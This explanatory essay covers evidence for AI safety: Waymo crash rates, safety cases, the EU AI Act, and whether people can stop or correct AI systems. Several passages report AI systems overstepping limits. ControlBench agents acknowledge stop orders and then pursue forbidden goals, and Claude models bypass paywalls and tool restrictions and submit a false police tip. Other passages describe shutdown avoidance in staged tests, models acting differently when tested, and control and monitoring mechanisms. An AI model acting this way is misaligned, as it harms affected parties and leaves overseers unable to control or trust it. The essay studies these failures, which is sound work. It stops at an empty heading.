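The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 per cent. Its cars had roughly 180 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a difference far too large to be chance. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures imply about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. This is also indirect evidence about deaths, since cars that seldom injure people badly probably seldom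 kill them. But injury data would not reveal a rare fault that kills without first causing many injuries.

Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven. They included only passenger vehicles, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of fault. Drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so the researchers raised the human figure.

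That last adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also found 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and it did not correct that figure for unreported crashes.

The company did this analysis itself, though it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, supports its findings. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The advantage was smaller in San Francisco, at 35 per cent, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4 per cent higher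 than that of human drivers.

The institute's researchers had to judge from written reports which minor incidents a human driver would have reported. They also found the federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, because companies must report crashes but not miles driven. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its competitors' crash rates.

The average human driver is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary traffic, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular car is as safe as it could be. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's cars also drive on slower roads. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study were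 on streets with speed limits under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

### Does the record belong to the current software?

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that the cars change constantly, so older miles may not reflect how the current cars drive (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that combining versions is common in vehicle safety research, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each new release separately before using it.

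After a software update, an increase in common harms is easier to detect than an increase in rare ones. Suppose a new version of Waymo's software has driven 5 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 19 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo, at its usual rate, about three. If the update had raised Waymo's crash rate to the human level, the company would probably notice. But human drivers would have caused only 0.05 deaths on average over the same distance, so even a large increase in Waymo's death rate could go unnoticed.

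Starting again from zero after each update would be too pessimistic, though, because engineers know something about a car before it is driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, a researcher objected to Kalra and Paddock's calculation because it is based only on a car's miles, whereas nobody would release a car without other reasons to trust it. It would be better to ask how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence.

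A hypothetical car is either good, with 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 2. If it drives 100 million miles without a death, an engineer who was 90 per cent sure beforehand that it was good should now be about 98 per cent sure, and one who was 50 per cent sure should be about 86 per cent sure. Their conclusions differ because the evidence in the safety case gave them different initial confidence. As the researcher admitted, strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and after the car is updated, its earlier miles become weaker evidence by an amount that engineers have to estimate.

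### Failures that never become crashes

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the Burlingame incident and a separate one in San Francisco, in which a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles. Sataua reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets but kept its taxis running on city streets. The company said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

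Waymo's recall earlier in the year was meant to stop its cars from entering construction zones. It followed 13 incidents in April and May, as Curry reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (2026), and the company gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The regulator found that cars kept entering construction zones after the changes.

These failures could not have affected the 82 per cent figure. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a comparison. A car that drives past road workers without touching anyone also adds nothing to a crash rate. A good average can therefore be accurate even if the cars behave dangerously in one kind of place.

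The same is true on city streets. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms, though there was no crash.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out some real crashes. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) counts this among 78 serious crashes over seven months, most of them apparently caused by other drivers. Waymo's comparison excludes it because it covers only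 crashes in which something touches the Waymo. This rule is reasonable, since police records also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit. But it hides crashes that a Waymo causes in this way, and very cautious cars may be prone to causing them.

Safety engineers track near misses and broken rules as well as injuries. In a safety case, one entry into a closed lane is evidence against the claim that the car recognises closures, whether or not anyone was there. Thirteen entries, followed by more after a fix, should defeat the claim until the company has better evidence. California's decision follows this logic by keeping the restriction until Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

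### What would count as a mile for an agent?

A mile is a convenient unit for measuring a car's safety because similar streets expose cars to similar dangers and people usually notice a crash. Choosing a unit for a general-purpose agent is much harder because it might book a restaurant table in one task and edit a payroll in the next.

Suppose a company counts tasks and wants 95 per cent confidence that its agent wrongly destroys data less than once in a million of them. The formula for driverless cars requires about 3 million tasks without such a failure. A popular agent could complete that many quickly. But users may not discover a missing file for months, or may never connect it with the agent. If people notice only a proportion *d* of failures, the number of tasks without a reported failure has to rise to

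*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/(*rd*)

If one failure in ten is noticed, that is 30 million tasks. The company would also have to know *d*, which is hard to measure because it depends on failures nobody noticed.

The mix of tasks matters just as much, because a record of three million restaurant bookings is little evidence of what an agent will do with access to a company's accounts. Waymo could adjust its benchmark for the districts where it drives because public bodies publish crash and mileage data. No comparable record exists of how often office workers delete the wrong file, so a company has no obvious human error rate to compare its agent with.

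The formula also assumes that failures are independent. Many copies of an agent run on the same model, so a hidden instruction that works on one may work on the others at the same time. A year without failures is also weak evidence that the system will withstand a new kind of attack.

For a narrow job, it is often better to limit the damage an agent can do than to estimate how often it will fail. Suppose a shop lets an agent approve refunds of up to £50, and a separate program stops it after 200 refunds a day. If the agent cannot change that program, the shop can lose at most £10,000 a day in refunds, however badly the model behaves. Showing this does not require testing the agent on millions of tasks. The approach works less well for agents that people value because they can do almost anything.

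### Safety cases for language models

Developers of the most capable language models cannot list every use in advance, so researchers have proposed safety cases that start from a few very serious outcomes and argue that the model will not cause them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument.

The simplest argument is that the model is unable to cause the harm. To argue that it could not help a novice attack a power grid, a developer would describe how such an attack might work, choose test tasks that are easier than the real attack, and show that the model fails them even when experts try hard to get its best performance. This argument is persuasive for weak models but stops working as models improve. By 2026, new models had helped increase the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software more than tenfold, so developers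 of the strongest models could hardly rely on this argument for hacking.

A developer can make a control argument, which claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. To test this, one team acts as a hostile model or user, and another checks whether monitors and access limits stop the attacks. The evidence is only as good as the attacking team, and adaptive attacks have broken many defences that passed easier tests.

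The third argument is that the model could cause harm but can be trusted not to. It relies on evidence about how the model behaves, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The last argument is deference, in which developers rely on the judgement of other AI systems they have reason to trust. Much of the problem then becomes showing that those systems are trustworthy.

None of these arguments yields a figure like 82 per cent. They are useful because the developer has to state what its confidence depends on, so outsiders can challenge it and the developer knows which new finding should stop a release. But the arguments are mostly about catastrophe. A business that wants an agent to answer patients' questions needs a separate safety case about wrong doses and missed emergencies. The company that made the underlying model cannot write that case without knowing how the business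 will use the model.

### What the law asks makers to show

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to follow something close to the safety engineer's method. These systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, or as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Under Article 9, providers must identify risks, reduce them and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

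Article 15 requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Providers must state its accuracy in the instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup systems. They must also protect it against attacks, including tampered training data and adversarial inputs. If it keeps learning after release, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its training.

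Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

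The Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Most providers of systems for uses such as hiring can carry out the assessment themselves, which leaves the problem of assessors who want the system to pass.

The EU regulates driverless cars under its vehicle-approval laws, so Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act do not apply to them directly. Lawmakers are supposed to add the Act's requirements to those laws later. California relies on permits, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists stricter criteria for safety readiness and wider data reporting among the state's new rules. The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose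 models. Developers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary code of practice, under which they justify in a report why a model's gravest risks are acceptable. This is the closest the EU comes to requiring a safety case for a language model.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until December 2027, a company can sell a hiring system in the EU without showing that it meets Article 14 or 15, though other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply.

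Late technical standards were a main reason for the delay. The Act does not define how much robustness is "appropriate" and leaves the detail largely to standards being written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, once the EU has formally listed the standard. The European Commission requested the standards in 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the two bodies missed. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management. The standards on robustness and human oversight were still in preparation. A standard can require a company to measure robustness and document the result, but it cannot set a meaningful pass mark until researchers know which measurements predict failures in use, a problem shared by everyone who tests these systems.

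## Can people stop, override or correct a system in use?

Many safety cases assume that somebody will step in when a system goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let people stop them, and Waymo has remote staff who assist its cars. But a person who can step in may still do so too late. Car engineers were rating drivers' chances of stepping in soon enough long before driverless taxi services existed.

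### How car engineers rate a driver's chances

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Li and colleagues use "controllability" to mean a property of the system, but the standard uses it in an older sense, to mean how likely a driver or someone else on the road is to avert harm after a fault. Engineers place each hazard in one of four controllability classes.

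| Class | Who could usually avert the harm | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | The radio suddenly becomes very loud |
| C1 | At least 99 per cent of people | The seat slides back slightly during a drive |
| C2 | At least 90 per cent | The headlights fail on an unlit road |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 per cent | The brakes fail |

Engineers combine this class with two other ratings, for how badly the hazard could hurt someone and how often drivers are in a situation where it matters. The result is either a level from A to D, with the strictest development rules at D, or no special level. If a fault could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. A manufacturer that can show drivers will cope may therefore do less work on the fault itself.

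To show this, it can give test drivers a simulated fault. If all 20 drivers in a test cope, the reasoning used for miles without a death gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 86 per cent of drivers would (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05). Under the standard's guidance, a test of about this size counts as support for C2. Showing 99 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 drivers with no failures, so claims of C1 depend largely on engineers' judgement.

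The ratings work best when a person is already driving. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its makers can't count a driver's skill in the rating. Partly automated cars are harder to rate because the driver may not be watching the road.

### Why people are slow to take back control

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hard ones. They also expect the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

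People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge noted that they cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, so operators are rusty when the plant does something unusual. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, leaving the operator to take over a much worse situation. More reliable automation gives operators less practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training.

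In a study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers needed to take over from a self-driving car. They put 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles an hour, and the car sometimes asked them to take control. Drivers who had been watching the road typically took about four and a half seconds, and those who had been reading took about six. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 200 yards in six seconds and half a mile in 26.

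Nothing in the experiment was urgent, and people probably react faster when they see a hazard. But a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not yet understand what is happening. Designers also have to plan for slow drivers, and they can't infer much about those drivers from the typical time.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel to prevent such crashes. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber had done too little to check that its drivers were paying attention.

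Carmakers can warn drivers earlier, track their eyes with a camera, and have the car pull over if they don't respond. The warning still depends on the car detecting that the driver needs to take over.

### Machines that learn from being interrupted

People can react too slowly to stop or correct a system. A system that learns may add another difficulty, because it can learn to avoid situations in which people intervene.

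*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, analyses how interrupting a system can affect what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which is more valuable. It often rains, and when it does, staff stop the robot and bring it inside. They only want to keep it dry, but the robot may learn that going outside brings little reward.

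Whether it does depends on the learning algorithm. Many algorithms keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the robot has received a reward *r* and is in a new situation *s*′. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then adjusts its estimate like this:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

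The learning rate *α* sets the size of the adjustment, and *γ* sets how much later rewards count. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses almost the same rule:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The "max" in Q-learning means the robot values the new situation by the best action available there. In Sarsa, *a*′ is the action the robot actually takes next, even when staff force that action.

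Suppose a robot earns 7 points for sorting indoors for a shift. A trip outside earns 10 if it fetches its boxes and 2 if it turns back, which happens when it rains, half the time. Walking out of the door earns nothing, and later rewards count in full. Q-learning values going out at 10, the better of the two outcomes, so the robot goes out. Sarsa values going out at the average of what actually happens, (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so the robot stays indoors. If there were a back door where staff could not catch the robot, Sarsa would learn to use it.

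Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually behaves as would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it. They proved that Q-learning has this property, provided the agent keeps exploring enough without interruption. Sarsa does not, but a small change fixes this. The changed update uses the next action the agent would have chosen itself, even when a person makes it do something else.

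The drawback of this protection is that an algorithm that disregards interruptions also learns nothing from them. If staff stop the robot because it is about to hit someone, it will try the same thing again unless they also change its reward. Developers who train today's language models with reinforcement learning mostly score whole attempts as they happened, which is closer to Sarsa, so an agent that loses points whenever somebody stops it could learn to avoid being stopped.

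The result covers only what a machine learns from past interruptions. In 2015, Russell and colleagues worried that a very capable system would avoid being switched off in order to finish its task. That concern applies even if nobody has ever interrupted the system.

### The off-switch game

Russell has summed up that worry as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The worry assumes a machine that is certain of its objective. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what would happen if the machine wanted to help a person but was unsure what would benefit them.

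"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot considering an action whose value to a person is *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can approve the action or switch the robot off.

A robot that decides alone has to rely on the average value of the action. The best it can expect is max(E[*U*], 0), where E means the average over everything it considers possible. A person who knows *U* will approve the action whenever *U* is positive and switch the robot off whenever it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less than the value of deciding alone:

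E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to *U* being +10 and 0.4 to *U* being −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person approves the action when *U* is +10 and blocks it when *U* is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. By its own estimate, the robot does better if it doesn't disable the switch.

If the person chooses wrongly with probability *ε*, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *ε*) − 0.4 × 10 × *ε*, or 6 − 10*ε*. That is more than the 2 from acting at once as long as the person errs less than 40 per cent of the time, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts at once. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot should defer if the person makes fewer mistakes than the robot would make alone.

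The robot must also treat being switched off as information. If it regarded a shutdown as a random event that happens half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2, so it would choose to act at once.

### What the off switch depends on in this model

The argument depends on several assumptions. The person must know, at least roughly, whether the action is good and usually choose accordingly. The robot must be trying to benefit that person and describe its plan honestly. Waiting must also do no harm, which is not true when a car is about to hit something.

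Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example in which a system should not defer to a person. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch, because the car already has the correct goal and the child does not understand driving.

The original analysis of the off-switch game modelled human error with a formula in which people choose wrongly mostly when little is at stake, and it often assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors. The robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This solution makes the model more widely applicable, but a designer would still need to know how often people err in the given situation.

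The main objection is that the machine defers only while it is uncertain about what people want. Once it has learned all it can about that, it gains nothing more by letting them overrule it, a problem critics call "fully updated deference". In the example, if the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that *U* is +10, it will wait only if the person errs less than 1 per cent of the time.

If the robot's confidence is justified, little is lost. But suppose its designers failed to account for people's concern for privacy. The robot assigns a 99 per cent probability to its plan being good and a 5 per cent probability to a person choosing wrongly. When somebody reaches for the switch, it calculates an 84 per cent chance that the person is mistaken. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors of this kind in a machine's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The machine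 is then most likely to resist when people need to switch it off.

A second difficulty arises when the machine knows things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to this case and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person may sometimes avoid being switched off. For example, an agent might know from a log file that an alarming update is harmless. Its user, who has not seen the log, would cancel the update, so the agent does better by installing it without asking. The user has no way of knowing whether the agent will be right about later updates, even if it is right about this one.

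The off-switch game identifies a reason for a machine to accept correction and the conditions under which that reason disappears, but it does not describe how developers build today's agents. They do not give a language model an explicit probability distribution over what its user wants, so whether an agent obeys an order has to be tested.

### Agents that acknowledge an order and carry on

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published such a test, ControlBench. In each of its 900 tasks, an agent's objective conflicts with an explicit limit or an order to stop. Each task also specifies a forbidden behaviour and a way of judging whether the agent did it anyway. The tasks are split evenly among six kinds of computer misuse, including spying on a company's internal systems and keeping unauthorised access to a machine.

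The researchers ran the tasks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. They compared the basic agent with two versions that had safeguards. One used SafeSkills, a collection of safety add-ons from OpenClaw's public library. The other used AutoSkills, which automatically selects the add-on for each step. The table shows the proportion of tasks in which the agent failed to yield.

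| Agent | All tasks | Spying on internal systems | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| With SafeSkills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| With AutoSkills | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The agents failed about 567 of 900 tasks without safeguards, and 522 or 531 with them. Many acknowledged the restriction and added a warning, then pursued the same goal by another route. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents treated orders as preferences expressed in conversation. A supervisor who read only an agent's replies might well think it had complied.

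The researchers generated candidate tasks with techniques known to make models misbehave, then kept those with a clear conflict, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent doing ordinary office work ignores an order to stop. They tested only one agent program and one model, and OpenAI has since released several more capable models. Their definition of failure covers both an agent that gives its user enough detail to carry on with a harmful plan and one that runs a forbidden command after an order to stop. The first failure is mostly about refusing harmful requests, and only the second is clearly about controllability.

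Both safeguards worked through add-ons to the agent, so the results do not show how well an external mechanism would perform. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that would check every action before it runs, remember earlier restrictions, and be able to pause or end the task. They describe it as a design target and did not build it. They accept that it could block useful work and would raise disputes about who may give the orders, but they consider it worthwhile where an agent's actions are hard to reverse.

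### Stopping an agent without making things worse

Participants in the 2026 Singapore meeting took a similar approach to interruptibility and human oversight, two of their ten principles for managing agents. Developers should put the means of stopping an agent outside its reasoning, for example by letting an administrator cancel its passwords or shut down the program that runs it. The shutdown also has to reach any other agents the agent has started and jobs it has scheduled, or they may keep running after it stops.

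Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a mechanism the company uses to stop models from breaking out of their test environment. A classifier, a separate program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious ones, checks for escape attempts. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster than waiting for somebody to read a log, but the classifier can make mistakes, and any attempt it misses goes ahead.

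Ending the task is not always the safest response. Suppose an agent is paying 100 employees and somebody shuts it down during the fortieth payment. The company may not know whether that payment went through, and 60 people have not been paid. Stopping a driverless car dead in a freeway lane can also be dangerous. The Singapore principles therefore favour graduated intervention, which gives people several responses of increasing strength, such as slowing the agent down, requiring approval for each payment, taking away its access to the bank, pausing it after the current payment, or shutting it down. Somebody has to decide in advance which signs of trouble call for which response, because there may be no time to discuss it.

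Developers should also provide rollback, a way of returning a system to an earlier state. If Replit's assistant had been working on a copy of the database, deleting it would have done little harm. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, but a company can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so that a person has time to cancel them. It can also arrange a task so that the irreversible steps come last, after someone has checked the rest.

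### Approvals that people stop reading

A common safeguard is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts. The person approving its requests is then much like Bainbridge's operator, watching a long series of events in which almost nothing goes wrong.

Suppose an agent asks a person to approve 300 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is harmful. At 15 seconds each, the approver spends 75 minutes a day on them and sees a harmful one about once every three days. After approving several hundred harmless requests, most people will click "yes" without reading. This is called approval fatigue, and it can leave a company worse off than if it required no approvals, if its managers believe that somebody is checking.

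The Singapore participants wanted approvals designed not to wear people out. One way is to ask for them less often. If the agent needs permission only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and makes 15 such requests a day, the approver can spend five minutes on each in the same 75 minutes. The other 285 actions then go ahead unchecked, so the developer has to make them reversible or confine them to a place where they can do little damage.

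Approvers should also see the details of the action. They are more likely to take a second look at a payment request if it shows £48,000 going to an account the company has never used before than if it only says "complete the supplier payment". The program that displays the request should take these details from the action itself, since an agent's own summary may be wrong, or an attacker may have influenced it through prompt injection.

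A company can also test whether its approval step works. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a company could similarly insert harmless but obviously wrong requests. If the approver accepts half of them, the company should not rely on the approval step to stop more than about half of the real wrong requests.

### Working around a limit instead of stopping

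Agents have gone past their limits on real websites as well as in benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form they should not have, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and getting around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

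According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the bypassing to persistence. When Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. This is a problem for anyone who relies on limits to control an agent, because the agent may treat a limit as a technical fault to work around.

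The cases had different causes, though. In one, somebody told Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It seems to have misjudged which step it had reached, which is closer to a robustness failure than to disobedience.

In another case, the same model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Weld and Etzioni's disk-cleaning agent did damage for the same reason. Bypassing the web tool's limits is the clearest failure of controllability, because Anthropic had set those limits to block unwanted actions.

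Another case became public later in the month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* reports that Claude bypassed a paywall to reach the state's aggregate voter counts without human authorisation. Anthropic said Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records. Anyone who paid could see the numbers, so the harm was small. But an agent that bypasses a paywall might also bypass a barrier that protects something more important.

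Claude sent the police tip on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, ten weeks later. The department's system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic could not correct the action before it knew about it, and the police website's form gave the company no way to undo the submission. On the day Anthropic published its findings, US officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties of such incidents, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

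Anthropic responded mainly with controls outside the model. It cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company's new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in a test. Stopping known cases is a useful minimum, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop new ones, just as a fixed list of attacks is a weak test of a defence.

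Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions. Such rewards would teach the persistence that caused trouble, so the change may address part of the cause. Anthropic still thinks alignment training alone may not be enough and wants several layers of safeguards. Cutting off internet access is the most dependable safeguard, but most customers could not use it because they want agents that can browse the web.

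In these incidents, models got around obstacles to a task, which is different from trying to keep themselves running. Some models have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement in staged tests, but researchers disagree about whether this reveals a real tendency or mostly reflects contrived scenarios with few alternatives. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) also points out this limitation of the tests.

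### What official calls for human control specify

By late 2026, companies and heads of government were also talking about human control. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

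That last rule would settle what Claude should have done at the paywall in Georgia. However, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and stating a priority does not make a model follow it. Many of the agents in ControlBench acknowledged restrictions and then broke them.

Political leaders have been less precise about human control. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants an international agreement on human oversight, independent checks and incident disclosure during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen earlier that month, and China's account of the meeting included the phrase "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions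 made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

These statements matter as signs of what governments might agree to, but an engineer could not build to them because they don't specify who may give an order, how quickly a system must obey, what should happen to work in progress, or how often it may fail. Under their wording, even an officer who approves 300 recommendations a day without reading them counts as "involved" in every decision.

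Older rules for cars are narrower and easier to check. A carmaker that rates a hazard as class C2 for controllability must justify its view that nine in ten drivers could avoid harm, and a driverless taxi company in California must answer a call from the fire department within 30 seconds. No government has published comparable figures for how quickly a general-purpose agent must stop.

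## Does work on today's systems prepare for more capable ones?

A government could require agents to stop within a set time of being told to, and companies could test today's agents against that requirement. But a pass in 2026 may be poor evidence about a far more capable agent a few years later. Some researchers think each generation of AI will have much the same problems as the last, so solving them now is good practice. Others expect a discontinuity, because a system that can defeat its overseers poses a problem that weaker systems do not.

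### The case for continuity

Paul Christiano made the case for practical work in Arbital's *A possible stance for AI control research*, written when he thought the problem was unlikely to matter soon. The essay recommends looking for "scalable" methods, which work no worse as AI improves, and testing them on existing systems. Researchers can then make the problem harder in stages, assuming less about future AI each time.

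Many methods that work now will stop working as AI becomes more capable. Suppose a firm trains an agent by having accountants grade the tax returns it prepares. The grades are useful while the accountants can follow the returns. Once the agent uses arrangements they don't understand, they will reward whatever looks correct. Christiano suggested that methods like this, in which users judge behaviour after the fact, may run into trouble as AI improves.

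Christiano thinks timing also favours work on existing techniques. If advanced AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble current systems, and today's research will matter a great deal. If it arrives in many decades, a larger and better-informed community will redo most of the work anyway. One reply is that some theoretical research has to happen in sequence, so starting early is valuable however many people join later. Christiano answered that this removes only the later community's advantage in numbers, and that later researchers would still have more time and better tools.

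Critics also objected that a researcher who followed this advice decades ago would have studied expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand, and that the results would be of little use today. Christiano thought such research would still have been a reasonable bet. He argued that even a 10 per cent chance of expert systems surpassing human abilities would have justified it, and that researchers could quickly make up for a lost decade of abstract theory. His reply rests on a guess about probabilities. But the objection is weaker now than it was then, because most forecasters who expect superhuman AI within a few years think it will develop from current language models.

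In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student, discussed the same question in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. He distinguished "ordinary" from "extraordinary" engineering and titled another section "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research". That year's larger research agenda had used the same headings for short-term and long-term problems.

More recent arguments for continuity rely on experience. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left an AI safety job because more speculative alignment work seemed pointless, thinks people can fail at alignment many times and recover, because training is so expensive and progress so smooth that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage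 over everyone else. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from the text they train on, which researchers did not foresee when the leading systems learned by playing games against themselves.

*Alignment is not solved* adds that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. If humans could work out how to do it, so could an AI with human-level research ability, and people would need to align only that AI. This makes the problem look much more like today's. But somebody would still have to judge whether the AI's solution is right, which is the same difficulty as with the accountants.

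### The case for a discontinuity

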